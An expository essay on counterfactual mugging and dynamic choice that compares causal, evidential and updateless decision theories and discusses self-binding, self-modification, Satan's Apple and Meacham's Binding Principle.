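# Whether an agent can lock itself into a fixed policy, and what follows when the same demand is repeated

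## The problem of keeping to a plan after the coin has landed

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, should choose when it is unsure what its choice will lead to. One branch, the theory of dynamic choice, deals with choices spread over time. Much of it concerns the fact that an agent can pick the best plan available and then find, halfway through, that its own reasoning favours dropping the rest. Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment that produces this result with only a coin and some money.

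The problem comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on the web forum LessWrong. Omega, an imagined predictor that never lies and is never wrong about what the agent would do, tells the agent that it tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks for $100. Had it landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would hand over the $100 after tails. The agent's answer has no other consequences. Nesov adds in a postscript that the coin lands the same way in practically every branch of the universe, so the agent cannot console itself with the thought of a luckier copy elsewhere. Omega will also never return, so the agent cannot gain a useful reputation by paying.

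Before the toss, the agent has two policies to compare. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in every situation it might meet. The usual measure for comparing policies is expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The comparison below assumes that each dollar is worth one unit of value.

| Policy | If heads | If tails | Expected utility before the toss |
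|---|---|---|---|
| Pay after tails | +$10,000 | −$100 | 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 |
| Refuse after tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The halves in the last column are the agent's prior, the probabilities it assigns before it receives the evidence. Once Omega reports tails, the agent updates, replacing the prior with probabilities that take the report into account. Heads now has probability zero, so paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0.

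The coin does not have to be fair for paying to be the better policy before the toss. If the prior probability of heads is p, paying has the higher expected value whenever 10,000p exceeds 100(1 − p), which is whenever p is above 1/101, or just under one per cent. After the coin lands tails, the probability of heads is zero, so no prize for heads, however large, can give paying a higher expected value than refusing.

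An agent is dynamically consistent if it still wants, when the time comes, to carry out the plan it judged best in advance. *Updateless Decision Theory*, by the LessWrong contributors abramdemski and JoshuaFox, calls an agent inconsistent if, given the chance to commit early, it would ever strictly prefer a different choice from the one it would make in the moment. Its everyday example is the alarm clock. People plan in the evening to get up early, then at six in the morning prefer a few more minutes in bed, because they give extra weight to whatever is close at hand. The agent facing Omega is in a stranger position because all that has changed is that it has learned how a coin landed, and a rational agent is supposed to welcome new information. Its tastes are the same, and it has not given in to temptation.

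### What three decision theories recommend

Expected utility does not settle which probability should link an act to its outcomes. Causal decision theory uses the probability that the outcome would come about if the agent performed the act. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, the theory favours acts that bring about good outcomes over acts that are merely signs of them. After the coin lands tails, a causal agent refuses to hand over $100 because it sees that doing so would cause nothing except the loss of the money.

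Evidential decision theory uses the probability of an outcome given that the agent performs the act, so an act can count as better because it is evidence of a good outcome, even if it does not cause that outcome. It differs from causal decision theory when, for example, a player in a prisoner's dilemma faces a psychological twin. Cooperating is strong evidence that the twin cooperates, though it does not cause the twin to do so. The two theories agree about Omega's demand, because an evidential agent that has seen tails already knows it cannot get the $10,000 and also refuses to pay.

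Causal and evidential agents would both have agreed to pay earlier, though at different times. Suppose Omega predicts by scanning the agent and running a simulation. According to abramdemski and JoshuaFox, a causal agent commits to paying if offered the chance before the scan, because its commitment then helps to cause what the simulation does. It declines if offered the chance after the scan, even if it doesn't yet know the result of the toss. An evidential agent agrees at any point until it learns the result, provided it regards its own decision as correlated with the simulated one, which is the usual assumption in this thought experiment.

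An agent that suspects it may be the simulation has an ordinary reason to pay, because if it is, its payment would bring about the $10,000. By the same arithmetic as before, a probability of about one per cent is enough, provided the simulated agent cares about the money its original receives. The standard treatment sets this possibility aside.

An updateless agent follows the policy that was best according to its prior, so it pays. The theory goes back to Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which models the case as a short program (with heads and tails swapped). The agent starts with $100. If its policy is to pay, it ends with nothing on one side of the coin and $10,100 on the other, an average of $5,050. If it refuses, it ends with $100 either way, so paying is better by an average of $4,950, the same figure as Nesov's.

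Agents that update on what they observe, whether causal or evidential, are updateful. As *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) makes explicit, such an agent becomes updateless if it both selects a decision rule instead of a single act and stops conditioning on what it has observed.

A small game shows why it needs the rule as well. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice of $10 or $20, but pays nothing if a simulation of the agent, shown the other side of the coin, chooses differently. An agent that scores each act separately can get stuck on $10 because it expects the simulation to choose $10, whereas an agent that scores whole policies chooses $20 whichever side it sees.

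An updateless agent still uses evidence. Dai gives the example of a program that must forecast each draw from an urn that starts with five red and five white balls. The best policy is to announce the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is the same forecast that updating would give. The two methods agree in most problems because what the agent does after one observation doesn't affect how well it does after another. Omega's problem is an exception because the payment after heads depends on what the agent does after tails.

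An ordinary card game can create the same link without a supernatural being. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a game in which Alice draws a high or low card, may show it to her opponent, and would rather he did not know when it is high. Once she has drawn a low card, showing it looks like pure gain, but if she always shows her low cards, her opponent can infer that any card she hides is high. To keep her high cards secret, she has to hide her low cards too and give up the advantage of showing them. An updateful Alice who has already seen that her card is low sees no reason to do so.

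### Four things called commitment

An obvious remedy is for the agent to commit itself. A commitment, in the broad sense, is anything done now that makes a later action more likely than the agent's later wishes alone would. A lock is a commitment that the agent cannot undo. It is absolute if it never fails and leaky if it fails with some probability. People have used these terms for at least four different things, and arguments about Omega go wrong when a writer proves something about one of them and applies it to another.

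Outside enforcement is the simplest way to keep to a plan. Nesov imagines a contract with a third party under which the agent loses $1,000 if it refuses Omega's request for $100. If the coin lands tails, the agent must choose between losing $100 and losing $1,000, so even an updateful agent pays Omega. The agent therefore never incurs the penalty, and the arrangement keeps its full expected value of $4,950. Physical force is the extreme case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens and told them to ignore his pleas.

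A person can change her incentives without an enforcer. The same entry describes someone who keeps failing to save for retirement and who hates to break a promise. She promises a worried friend that she will put aside part of her pay, so spending that money would now mean breaking her word. The distinction from the contract with the $1,000 penalty is not sharp, since the contract also works through an incentive. But the contract depends on the third party's ability to collect, whereas the promise depends on the saver continuing to dislike breaking her word.

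Changing an agent's decision procedure leaves the payoffs as they were but alters how the agent chooses among them. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a robber who orders a man to open his safe and threatens to shoot his children if he refuses. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, so threats no longer work on him. A program could do something less drastic by rewriting its own code (self-modification) so that it pays Omega regardless of what its old procedure would have computed.

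The remaining option is simply to intend to follow the plan. In a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka, a billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. The billionaire pays in the morning, and the recipient keeps the money even without drinking. Most people would gladly drink the toxin for a million dollars. But by the afternoon there is nothing left to gain by drinking it, and a clear-headed person who foresees this at midnight may be unable to form the intention. Philosophers disagree about whether having made a plan can by itself give an agent a reason to carry it out.

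In Nesov's story, the agent cannot commit itself in advance by signing a contract, because it hears of the game only after the coin has landed and Omega has told it the result. By then, an agent that does not want to lose $100 has no reason to sign a contract that would make it lose $100. The same applies to any other incentive designed for this particular game. Whether Omega gets the money depends only on what Nesov calls the agent's "ritual of cognition".

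The story leaves open the possibility that the agent made a more general change long before, deciding to treat every such offer as it would have wished in advance to treat it. Causal theorists can approve of this preparation without approving of the act it leads to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports one causal view of this kind about Newcomb's problem, an older puzzle in which a predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it foresaw that the agent would leave a second, smaller prize on the table. On that view, it can be rational to cultivate the disposition to leave the smaller prize, although leaving it is irrational.

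### Bounded agents

A general commitment has to cover games the agent has not yet heard of, and its value depends on which games those are. A commenter beneath Nesov's post invented No-mega, who pays $10,000 to agents that would have refused to pay Omega. If the agent meets No-mega with probability p and Omega with probability 1 − p, paying Omega is worth $4,950(1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. Defenders of paying answered that the story stipulates Omega and nobody else. That is a fair reading, but it is less help to an agent that must choose its policy before it knows which game it will face.

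Any real agent is in that position, and it is also bounded, with limited computing power, memory and awareness of what might happen. Limited computing power soon becomes a problem, because an agent that may face n different yes-or-no situations has 2ⁿ policies to choose from. That is about a million for twenty situations and, for three hundred, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* raises the possibility that a finite agent might therefore do better to update, since moving to new beliefs can take less computation than working out beforehand how every policy would respond to every observation. A bounded agent also doesn't know all the consequences of what it already believes, so it may be unsure even what its own program would do on a given input.

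In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin distinguish limited awareness from ordinary uncertainty. An uncertain agent has a probability for each possibility, whereas an unaware agent has failed to conceive of some possibility, like a player who discovers a crucial rule in the middle of a board game. An agent that had never thought of No-mega would have no p to put into the sum above. This matters for updateless theory, which, according to *Embedded Agency*, "only makes sense if the earlier self can foresee all possible situations".

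Two questions remain open for a bounded agent. The first is whether it can lock in the policy of paying, so that nothing it later thinks or does will undo it. The second is what it should do if Omega, contrary to Nesov's postscript, returns with another demand based on the same coin flip.

There are four main positions. Advocates of self-modification hold that an agent that expects such cases should rewrite its decision procedure beforehand so that it will pay. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) discuss other puzzles in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, where they hold that a rational agent may do badly simply because it cannot bind itself. On that view, an agent that cannot bind itself should refuse Omega and regard the lost $4,950 as bad luck. Defenders of resolute choice, such as David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, hold that a rational agent can keep to a plan it did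 well to adopt even if nothing binds it to do so, and updateless theorists reach much the same conclusion about Omega by evaluating policies from the prior. Macé and colleagues propose that the agent follow the policy it should have committed to at the outset, but reconsider which policy that was whenever it becomes aware of a possibility it had missed.

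## The view that an agent should rewrite itself in advance

Suppose an agent learns on Monday that Omega will examine its code on Tuesday and then toss the coin. The agent can edit its code, and it knows that its current code would make it refuse to hand over $100 after tails. Rewriting the code on Monday so that it will pay raises its expected gain from zero to $4,950. The agent needs no unusual theory of rationality to prefer this, because the rewrite changes what Omega will find and so causes Omega to give it $10,000 if the coin lands heads.

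Benja Fallenstein (2010), in *Self-modification is the correct justification for updateless decision theory*, called this the most convincing argument for updateless decision theories. A theory that recommends refusing to pay after tails also recommends, the day before, that the agent stop following it. If an agent following such a theory can rewrite its own code and expects that it might meet Omega, it will replace the theory.

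People who disagree about what to do after tails can still agree about what to do on Monday. Discussing Newcomb's problem, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that anyone who can commit, before the prediction, to leaving the smaller prize should do so. He describes the commitment as turning the future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without deciding anything.

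Rewriting can be worthwhile even if Omega is unlikely to appear. *Precommitting to paying Omega* (topynate, 2009), an early reply to Nesov, multiplies the $4,950 by the probability that Omega appears and by the probability that the altered agent pays. If Omega has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing and the new code is sure to stay in force, the rewriting is worth about half a cent, which can still be more than a line of code costs. Omega's predictions don't have to be perfect either. If they are right with probability a, a payer expects 5,000a − 50 dollars and a refuser expects 5,000(1 − a), so paying is the better policy whenever a is above 0.505.

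In the discussion under the 2010 post, Fallenstein added a $1 entry fee, due before the toss. Given what the agent knows before the toss, it should pay the dollar and plan to pay the $100, but given what it knows after tails, it should keep the $100. An agent that acts on each judgement in turn loses the dollar and wins nothing, even after heads, because Omega foresees the refusal. An agent that foresaw its own refusal would keep the dollar but turn down a bet worth $4,949.

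Fallenstein concluded that paying is not the best act given what the agent knows after the coin lands tails, and that choosing by yesterday's knowledge is "just the best of the bad alternatives". The essay *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* draws a similar distinction, treating payment as something like "cooperating with your past self", a consideration from outside decision theory.

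The modesty is justified, because an agent can have good reason to make itself irrational, as the father in Parfit's example did when he took the drug. An opponent can therefore agree that the agent was wise to rewrite itself on Monday and still call Tuesday's payment irrational. Advocates of rewriting can accept that description, since the agent's expected gain is the same either way. But they cannot then use the argument to defend payment by an agent that never rewrote itself.

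topynate accepted this consequence. The post imagines Omega arriving late at night at the author's bedside, proving its powers on request and asking for the money. The answer is "Right. No, I don't want to give you $100." Once the coin has landed, the earlier wish to be a payer has no hold on the decision. What would have worked is an act that removed the option of refusing, such as giving a trusted intermediary access to a bank account with orders to pay. Failing that, the author would have needed a change to the brain that made paying feel more rewarding than keeping the money, and topynate did not know how to make one.

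Organisations may find it easier to rewrite themselves in advance. The commenter brianm compared Omega's game with nuclear deterrence. Retaliating after an attack saves nobody, but a government gains if its enemy expects retaliation. It can therefore appoint officers who will fire, test them with simulated attacks and remove those who hold back. topynate described this as an institution modifying itself because it had worked out that it would not otherwise retaliate.

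### What a causal agent turns itself into

The argument shows that a causal agent would rewrite itself, but the resulting agent would not be updateless.

On Monday evening, the agent decides how its new code should treat every predictor it may meet. For an Omega that will examine the code on Tuesday, a rule to pay is worth $4,950. Suppose another predictor offers the same game but copied the agent's code on Sunday and has already made its prediction. Let h be the probability that it predicted payment. A causal agent treats h as fixed, because nothing it does on Monday can affect what happened on Sunday. It expects 5,000h − 50 dollars if its new code pays and 5,000h dollars if its new code refuses. Paying loses $50 whatever h is, so the agent writes an exemption. Its finished program pays predictors that looked at the code after Monday evening and refuses those that looked earlier.

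The exemption doesn't help the agent. A perfect predictor with Sunday's code can work out that the agent will write the exemption, so h is zero and the agent gets nothing after heads. An agent disposed not to write one would have had an expected gain of $4,950 from the same predictor.

Writers on the subject call the new program "son of CDT", after the initials of causal decision theory. Arbital's *Son of CDT*, an entry on an explanatory website, says the moment of creation has "magical significance" for such a program. In Newcomb's problem, the program leaves the smaller prize if the predictor examined the program itself, but not if the predictor examined only the agent that wrote it. A causal agent would not adopt the simpler rule of always leaving the smaller prize because, by its own reckoning, that rule would lose $1,000 every time the prediction had been made before the rewrite.

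Soares and Fallenstein (2014) show in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that an agent that reasons causally at time t will rewrite itself to do, from then on, whatever causal reasoning carried out at t would have picked. The rewritten agent will do well in problems of this type that begin after t and badly in those that began before.

One example is a program that will play a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Before the copying, the program can rewrite itself to cooperate, which causes both copies to cooperate and earns it 2 instead of 1. After the copying, it regards the other program's choice as independent of its own. If the other cooperates with probability r, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2r and defecting has one of 2r + 1, so neither program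 sees any reason to rewrite itself, and both end up with 1. The program has the same preferences and the same theory before and after the copying, so its decision changes only because of the timing.

Cooperating also does better against an inexact copy. If the opponent makes the same choice nine times in ten, a cooperator averages 1.8 and a defector 1.2. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that an artificial agent's own programmers, who know its inner workings, could be an opponent of this kind.

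An evidential agent also rewrites itself, but it exempts only the bets that it already knows it has lost.

### A blackmailer with the original code

A causal agent that rewrites itself loses only in games that started before the rewrite. Soares and Fallenstein argue that this exemption still matters, because anyone who holds the agent's original code can start such a game at any time.

In one thought experiment, a program has grown rich on the stock market, and a researcher can predict perfectly what it will do by reading its code. The researcher has a virus that would cost each of them at least $150 million. Once released, it can be stopped only if the program pays him $100 million within a day. The researcher is cautious and releases the virus only if he is confident that the program will pay. A causal agent would pay $100 million after the release to avoid losing $150 million, so the researcher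 blackmails it. He would not blackmail a program that was sure to refuse, so a causal agent that can rewrite itself before he gets its code makes itself refuse.

In the harder version, which Soares and Fallenstein call Retro Blackmail, the researcher already has a copy of the program's original code. The program knows this and still has a chance to rewrite itself before he decides whether to release the virus. He knows about that chance too and allows for it in his prediction. The causal agent sees its options like this:

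| | The researcher predicts payment and releases the virus | The researcher predicts refusal and does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old code and pay if blackmailed | −$100 million | $0 |
| Rewrite to refuse | −$150 million | $0 |

The predictor works from an old copy of the agent's code, so the causal agent assumes its decision cannot affect which column it is in. Keeping the old code is better in one column and no worse in the other, so the agent does not rewrite itself. But if the predictor is perfect, only two of the four boxes are possible. An agent that would keep its code loses $100 million, and one that would rewrite it loses nothing.

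If the causal agent is sure that the prediction will go against it, it would even pay up to $49 million to stop somebody from rewriting it to refuse blackmail, because refusing would cost it $50 million more than giving in. An earlier chance to rewrite itself would not help, because even before the theft the agent would reason that the researcher will read the original version and that no later edit can change what that version would do.

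Soares and Fallenstein use the case to answer people who would leave decision theory to the machines because an intelligent system will notice and correct its own mistakes. A causal agent corrects the mistakes it can see, but it does not see this one as a mistake. Choosing whole policies instead of single acts is not enough to fix this, because the agent would still take the prediction as given. It would also have to treat its decision as the output of a procedure that the researcher is running too, so that his prediction matches whatever it decides. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein had made only partial attempts to state that idea precisely.

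The case shows a limit of the self-modification argument. An agent that starts out using causal decision theory and improves itself by its own standards will end up paying some Omegas and refusing others, depending on when they read its code. An agent will pay all of them only if someone builds it that way from the start.

### A coin thrown a million years ago

In these cases, the agent could have rewritten itself, or been designed better, early enough. Fallenstein's 2010 post describes a bet that was settled before any agent could rewrite itself. People usually retell it with a coin, but in the original, Omega used a digit of pi too far along for anyone to compute in time.

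Omega appears to an artificial agent and says that Omega calculated the digit a million years ago. If the digit was odd, Omega built a device that will destroy the solar system if the agent presses a certain button. If the digit was even, Omega predicted whether the agent would press the button. It immediately destroyed the Earth if it predicted that the agent would not press, and turned Alpha Centauri purple if it predicted that the agent would.

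For someone who knows nothing about the digit, pressing is the slightly better policy. Either policy gives humanity an even chance of survival, but if things go wrong, the world ends now under a policy of pressing and ended a million years ago under a policy of not pressing. However, nobody has ever seen Alpha Centauri purple, so everyone who has ever lived has had evidence that the digit is odd and that pressing would therefore destroy everything. On this telling, no human has ever had a reason to become someone who would press, or to build a machine that would.

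Fallenstein concluded in 2010 that the agent should not press. An agent should pay in muggings that it does not yet know it has lost, and refuse in those it already knew it had lost when it adopted updateless reasoning. Wei Dai asked how to build such a machine. Fallenstein suggested putting the builder's knowledge into the prior by giving a low probability to any world with a purple Alpha Centauri. The machine could infer from this that the digit is odd. The post extends the argument to a case where Omega used the first digit of pi. That digit is 3, and few people would want a machine to risk the solar system for a world in which it is even.

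Fallenstein admitted that a rule is less tidy if it has a starting date than if it applies from the beginning of time, but argued that the rule with a starting date does better in the worlds nobody can yet rule out.

Some agents could still have had a reason to rewrite themselves in advance. People knew the colour of the star but not that Omega had tied a bet to it. Before hearing from Omega, an agent cannot tell which familiar facts will mean it has lost an old bet and which will mean it has won. An evidential agent might therefore adopt a general policy of honouring such bets, even if it already knew all of astronomy. A causal agent would still decline, because it cannot affect a prediction made a million years ago.

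Several commenters raised a different objection. When the digit is even, Omega predicts what the agent would do if told that Alpha Centauri is not purple. The predicted agent has the same apparent evidence as the real one, so a procedure that relies on that evidence will do so in both cases. If the predicted agent concludes that the digit must be odd and leaves the button alone, Omega destroys the Earth.

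Fallenstein later came to accept this view, using the concept of an l-zombie (short for "logical zombie"). An l-zombie is a person who could have existed but does not. A program would compute that person's every thought if somebody ran it, but nobody ever does. If the ancient coin had landed the other way, the people now looking at an ordinary sky would be l-zombies. They would still reason that they exist and so must be on the losing side of the bet, and Omega's prediction of their refusal would still do damage in the real world. The real people cannot be the only ones who reason this way, because they and the l-zombies follow the same procedure. Fallenstein therefore concluded that one should pay even when the coin is a million years old. A later post, *SUDT*, maintains that the argument for the updateless answer holds even if there are no l-zombies.

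Fallenstein's other reason for the change came from cases in which an agent's choice affects whether it faces the choice. In one case, Omega wakes a man in 2100 and gives him a button that harms him if he presses it. Omega gives him the button only if humanity has flourished and he will press it, or if humanity has died out and he will not. If he updates in the obvious way on having received the button, he concludes that pressing it makes it almost certain that humanity flourished. So he presses it, which hurts him and does nothing for humanity. Fallenstein could not find a general way of updating that avoided such results.

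After the change of mind, the self-modification argument can no longer be the whole justification for paying. An agent could never have rewritten itself before a million-year-old coin was tossed. If it should still pay, the reason has to be that its procedure should do well across all the situations in which something might run or predict that procedure, including situations the agent knows are not its own. This is a much larger claim than the one about Monday evening, and a person can accept the argument about Monday without accepting it.

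### Which policy to lock in

An agent that can rewrite itself in time still has to choose which policy to lock in, because it might meet No-mega, the predictor from the comments under *Counterfactual Mugging* that rewards those who would refuse Omega. Locking in payment is best only if p, the probability of meeting No-mega instead of Omega, is below about 0.33, so Omega has to be slightly more than twice as likely as No-mega.

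One commenter argued that No-mega can be ignored because the two predictors are about equally likely to exist. With these prizes, equal likelihood favours refusing. At p = 0.5, payment is worth $2,475 and refusal $5,000, because No-mega always rewards a refuser, whereas Omega rewards a payer only half the time. A better reply adds a third predictor, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have paid Omega. If it is exactly as likely as No-mega, the two cancel out, and any chance of meeting Omega favours payment. But a bounded agent has no records of such beings from which to judge whether the two are equally likely.

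Human versions of the two predictors may be a better guide. Someone who lends money only to people he expects to repay it, even when he could not force them to, roughly resembles Omega. Someone who seeks out and rewards people who would cheat such a lender resembles No-mega, and is probably rarer. That suggests a low p for most agents, though any exact figure would be a guess. The commenter who invented No-mega couldn't rule out fallible human versions of either predictor and chose not to commit either way for the time being.

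Nesov replied that an agent would bind itself to pay the $100 only in exactly the situation he described, not to anyone who asked. This restriction protects the agent from impostors but does not help with No-mega, which pays according to what the agent would do in exactly that situation. An agent that has heard of No-mega can add a clause about it, but the clause earns the $10,000 only if No-mega asks how the agent would treat Omega while knowing that No-mega exists.

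The agent must also decide how large a loss the lock should cover. In one commenter's version of the game, Omega would have explained after heads how to build a safe superintelligence, and after tails it asks the agent to murder fifteen people. If the agent has locked in the general principle of doing whatever it would earlier have wished to commit to, it must commit these murders, just as it must pay the $100 in the original game. topynate did not think it sensible to give that principle unlimited weight, and came to think it was a mistake to have assumed that the rewriting had no drawbacks. A person who could commit those murders and feel content afterwards would have to have become someone their Monday self did not want to be.

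## The view that an agent without a lock should refuse to pay

An agent may meet Omega without having rewritten itself to pay, perhaps because it never thought to or had no means to. Many causal decision theorists would say that such an agent should keep its $100 after tails, because lacking a lock is a misfortune, like lacking money, and not a sign of bad reasoning.

Arntzenius and colleagues defend this view of binding with a puzzle that involves no coin and no predictor.

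### Satan's Apple

Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, numbers them and lets Eve take whichever she likes. She eats whatever she takes, but must leave the Garden of Eden only if she takes infinitely many pieces. Eve wants most of all to stay, and after that to eat as much apple as possible.

Satan advises Eve to think about one piece at a time. If she takes only finitely many of the other pieces, adding piece 1 gives her more apple, and she can still stay in the Garden because the total is finite. If she takes infinitely many others, she will have to leave anyway and might as well have piece 1 too. Either way, she does better to take it. The same is true of every other piece, so Eve takes them all and has to leave the Garden.

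Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, assigns values to the outcomes in the story. Piece 1 is half the apple and is worth 1/2 to Eve, piece 2 is worth 1/4, and so on, while expulsion is worth −10. Satan makes his offers faster and faster, so he finishes all of them in two minutes. Taking nothing is worth 0 and taking everything is worth 1 − 10 = −9. If Eve had stopped after ten pieces, she would have had about 0.999 and stayed in the Garden.

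If Eve must choose all her pieces at once, Satan's argument is mistaken. Arntzenius and colleagues compare her with someone choosing an outfit from a finite wardrobe. If one pair of green trousers goes better than any other pair with every combination of the remaining clothes, the best outfit must include it. That reasoning assumes there is a best outfit, but Eve has no best selection, because she can improve any finite selection by adding a piece. She can ignore Satan and pick some large finite number of pieces.

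The puzzle is harder if she decides on the pieces in turn. With a lock, she can commit herself to taking the first million and no more. Without one, her best choice depends on how she expects it to affect her later choices. If she believes that taking piece 1 would lead her to take all the others, and that refusing it would lead her to refuse them all, she should refuse it. Arntzenius and colleagues hold that if she is instead sure that her current choice won't influence her later ones, she is rationally required to take every piece, even though she can foresee the result.

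They think it would not help her to resolve at the start to take a million pieces and stop. When piece 1,000,001 arrives, she is free to drop the resolution, and taking the piece still has a higher expected utility than refusing it.

To make the conclusion easier to accept, Arntzenius and colleagues replace Eve with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each of whom decides about one piece for her. Adviser 37 cannot affect what the others do, so he serves Eve best by taking piece 37. The others reason the same way, and Eve loses the Garden although nobody advised her badly. An evidential theorist could reply that if the advisers are alike, one adviser's refusal is evidence that the others refuse too. Arntzenius and colleagues, who are causal theorists, do not count that as a reason to refuse.

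They also deny that Eve's choices could be irrational as a series if each is rational by itself. People face particular decisions at particular times, so a rule about whole series would give Eve no motive to decide differently at any point. They conclude that rational people in her position suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind".

The comparison with the advisers is questionable. They are strangers who cannot communicate, whereas Eve is one person who remembers her plan, and defenders of resolute choice think this difference matters. A later paper, *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, adds that agents like Eve are vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that each look attractive but together leave the agent poorer. Philosophers usually take this as a sign of incoherent preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, but Eve's preferences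 have no obvious fault.

### How Eve's choices compare with Omega's demands

Suppose Omega makes a series of demands after the coin lands tails. At each one, the agent's reason to keep its money seems as compelling as Eve's reason to take the next piece. Neither agent's tastes change, and both would act differently if they could fix all their choices in advance.

However, Eve's trouble depends on the series being infinite, so that no single piece determines whether she must leave. Suppose there are only twenty pieces and she must leave only if she takes them all. She can then see that taking the last piece would get her expelled, so she refuses it and enjoys the other nineteen without needing a lock. Omega, by contrast, can create the problem with a single demand, because an agent that would refuse it has already given up $4,950 in expected value.

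Eve's story also has no predictor. She is punished for what she actually takes, and she ends up worse off, by her own standards, than if she had refused everything. After tails, an agent that refuses Omega is $100 richer than one that pays, and refusing would have lost it money only if the coin had landed heads. It should therefore be easier to accept that an unbound agent may refuse Omega than that Eve may take every piece. In a long series of demands on one coin flip, the agent that pays loses more with each demand.

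Eve knows the rules and the outcome from the start and learns nothing later that she would have to set aside, so she could escape by choosing a whole plan and following it. The agent facing Omega must also choose as if it had not heard that the coin landed tails.

Eve needs a more reliable lock than an agent who faces a single demand from Omega. Against that single demand, a lock that fails once in ten million times would be almost as good as a perfect one. But if Eve's lock leaves an independent one-in-ten-million chance that she accepts each further piece, she will accept infinitely many with probability 1.

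### The Binding Principle

Meacham turns the defence of Eve into a general rule, which he calls the Binding Principle. Under this principle, a counterintuitive result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Arntzenius and colleagues did not state the rule in their paper, but they confirmed to Meacham that they held it.

Being able to bind oneself could mean having extra options, so that at each step Eve could choose an act that takes her straight to wherever a given plan would have led. It could also mean having the same options as anyone else but enough willpower to carry out any plan. Meacham argues that the principle requires extra options. Willpower alone would not help Eve as long as she follows standard decision theory, because her plan would require her to refuse piece 1,000,001, and under that theory she should take it.

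The principle affects an old dispute about Newcomb's problem. People who leave the smaller prize usually get a million dollars, while people who take both boxes usually get only a thousand. Evidential theorists, who favor leaving the smaller prize, therefore ask causal theorists, who favor taking both boxes, why they aren't rich.

Causal theorists have replied that evidential agents also do badly in some cases. If both boxes are transparent, an evidential agent that sees a million dollars in one will take the other as well. The predictor foresees this and leaves out the million. Frank Arntzenius added a case in which an agent bets on ten baseball games, and the Yankees have a 90 per cent chance of beating the Red Sox in each. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win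 the bet. A causal agent ignores this, backs the Yankees every time and can expect to finish $7 ahead. An evidential agent backs the Red Sox whatever it hears, because winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. It can expect to lose $7.

Meacham points out that these replies fail if the Binding Principle is true. An evidential agent with a lock would commit itself to taking one box before looking, and to betting on the Yankees before hearing from the predictor. The losses of an evidential agent without a lock would then count only as the result of lacking one. But if the predictor in Newcomb's problem made its prediction before the agent's birth, a causal agent would take both boxes even with a lock available. The principle therefore favours evidential theory, although causal theorists introduced it to protect standard theory.

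The same reasoning applies to Omega. Under the principle, an unbound causal agent has an excuse for refusing if it would have used a lock when offered one. But it has no excuse if Omega made its prediction earlier, as the predictor with Sunday's code did, because a causal agent would then turn down even a perfect lock.

Meacham also considers whether a theory recommends itself, a question he takes from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. A theory recommends itself if its followers' behaviour is among the strategies it ranks highest. Meacham sets aside innocent failures, such as those that arise because a follower expects to forget things or to acquire different tastes. Evidential theory still fails, because it ranks always taking one transparent box above what its followers do. Causal theory also fails, because it ranks taking a hundred pieces of apple above taking them all. In each case, followers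 who could bind themselves would adopt the higher-ranked strategy, so the Binding Principle excuses these failures too.

Unbound agents can meet disaster even in a finite series of choices. In another of Meacham's cases, a man stands halfway between Damascus and Aleppo. Weeks ago Death, a very reliable predictor, predicted which city the man would go to, and is now waiting there. Each city is an hour away and night falls in five hours. If he is still on the road by then, jackals will eat him, which is a worse way to die. As he walks towards Aleppo, he grows more confident that Death is there, so, reasoning causally, he turns back towards Damascus, until he begins to suspect that Death is there instead. After four hours of walking back and forth, he is tired and thirsty and has to make for the nearer city. He could foresee all this at the start, and with a lock he would have picked a city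 and walked straight to it.

### Meacham's objection and his alternative

Meacham thinks the Binding Principle is false. Giving Eve a lock gives her a different decision to make, so the fact that she would have been fine with one does not justify a theory's advice to her without one. Omniscience would also be useful, but that does not excuse a theory that gives bad advice to people who lack it.

He compares the principle with a defence some causal theorists have offered in the case of Death. If the man could choose his city by tossing a coin that Death could not predict, he would have an even chance of survival and would no longer keep changing his mind about which city to choose. But the man in the original story has no such coin and still needs to know what to do.

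There would be a good excuse for standard theory if no theory could do better for agents without locks. Meacham answers this by constructing one that can, which he calls cohesive decision theory. It compares comprehensive strategies, each of which assigns an act to every decision problem the agent could face. The score of a strategy s is

CoEU(s) = Σ ic(w : s) × iu(w),

where the sum runs over all possible worlds w. The term iu(w) is the value of a world by the agent's initial preferences, and ic(w : s) is its initial probability on the supposition that the agent follows s. This supposition can be causal or evidential. The agent then does whatever the highest-scoring strategy prescribes for its present situation.

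In effect, the agent does what it would have bound itself to do, without binding itself. Eve has no highest-scoring strategy, but Meacham allows such an agent to choose one that comes close enough, so she may stop at a large finite number. An agent that follows the evidential version and initially gives heads and tails equal probability will pay Omega.

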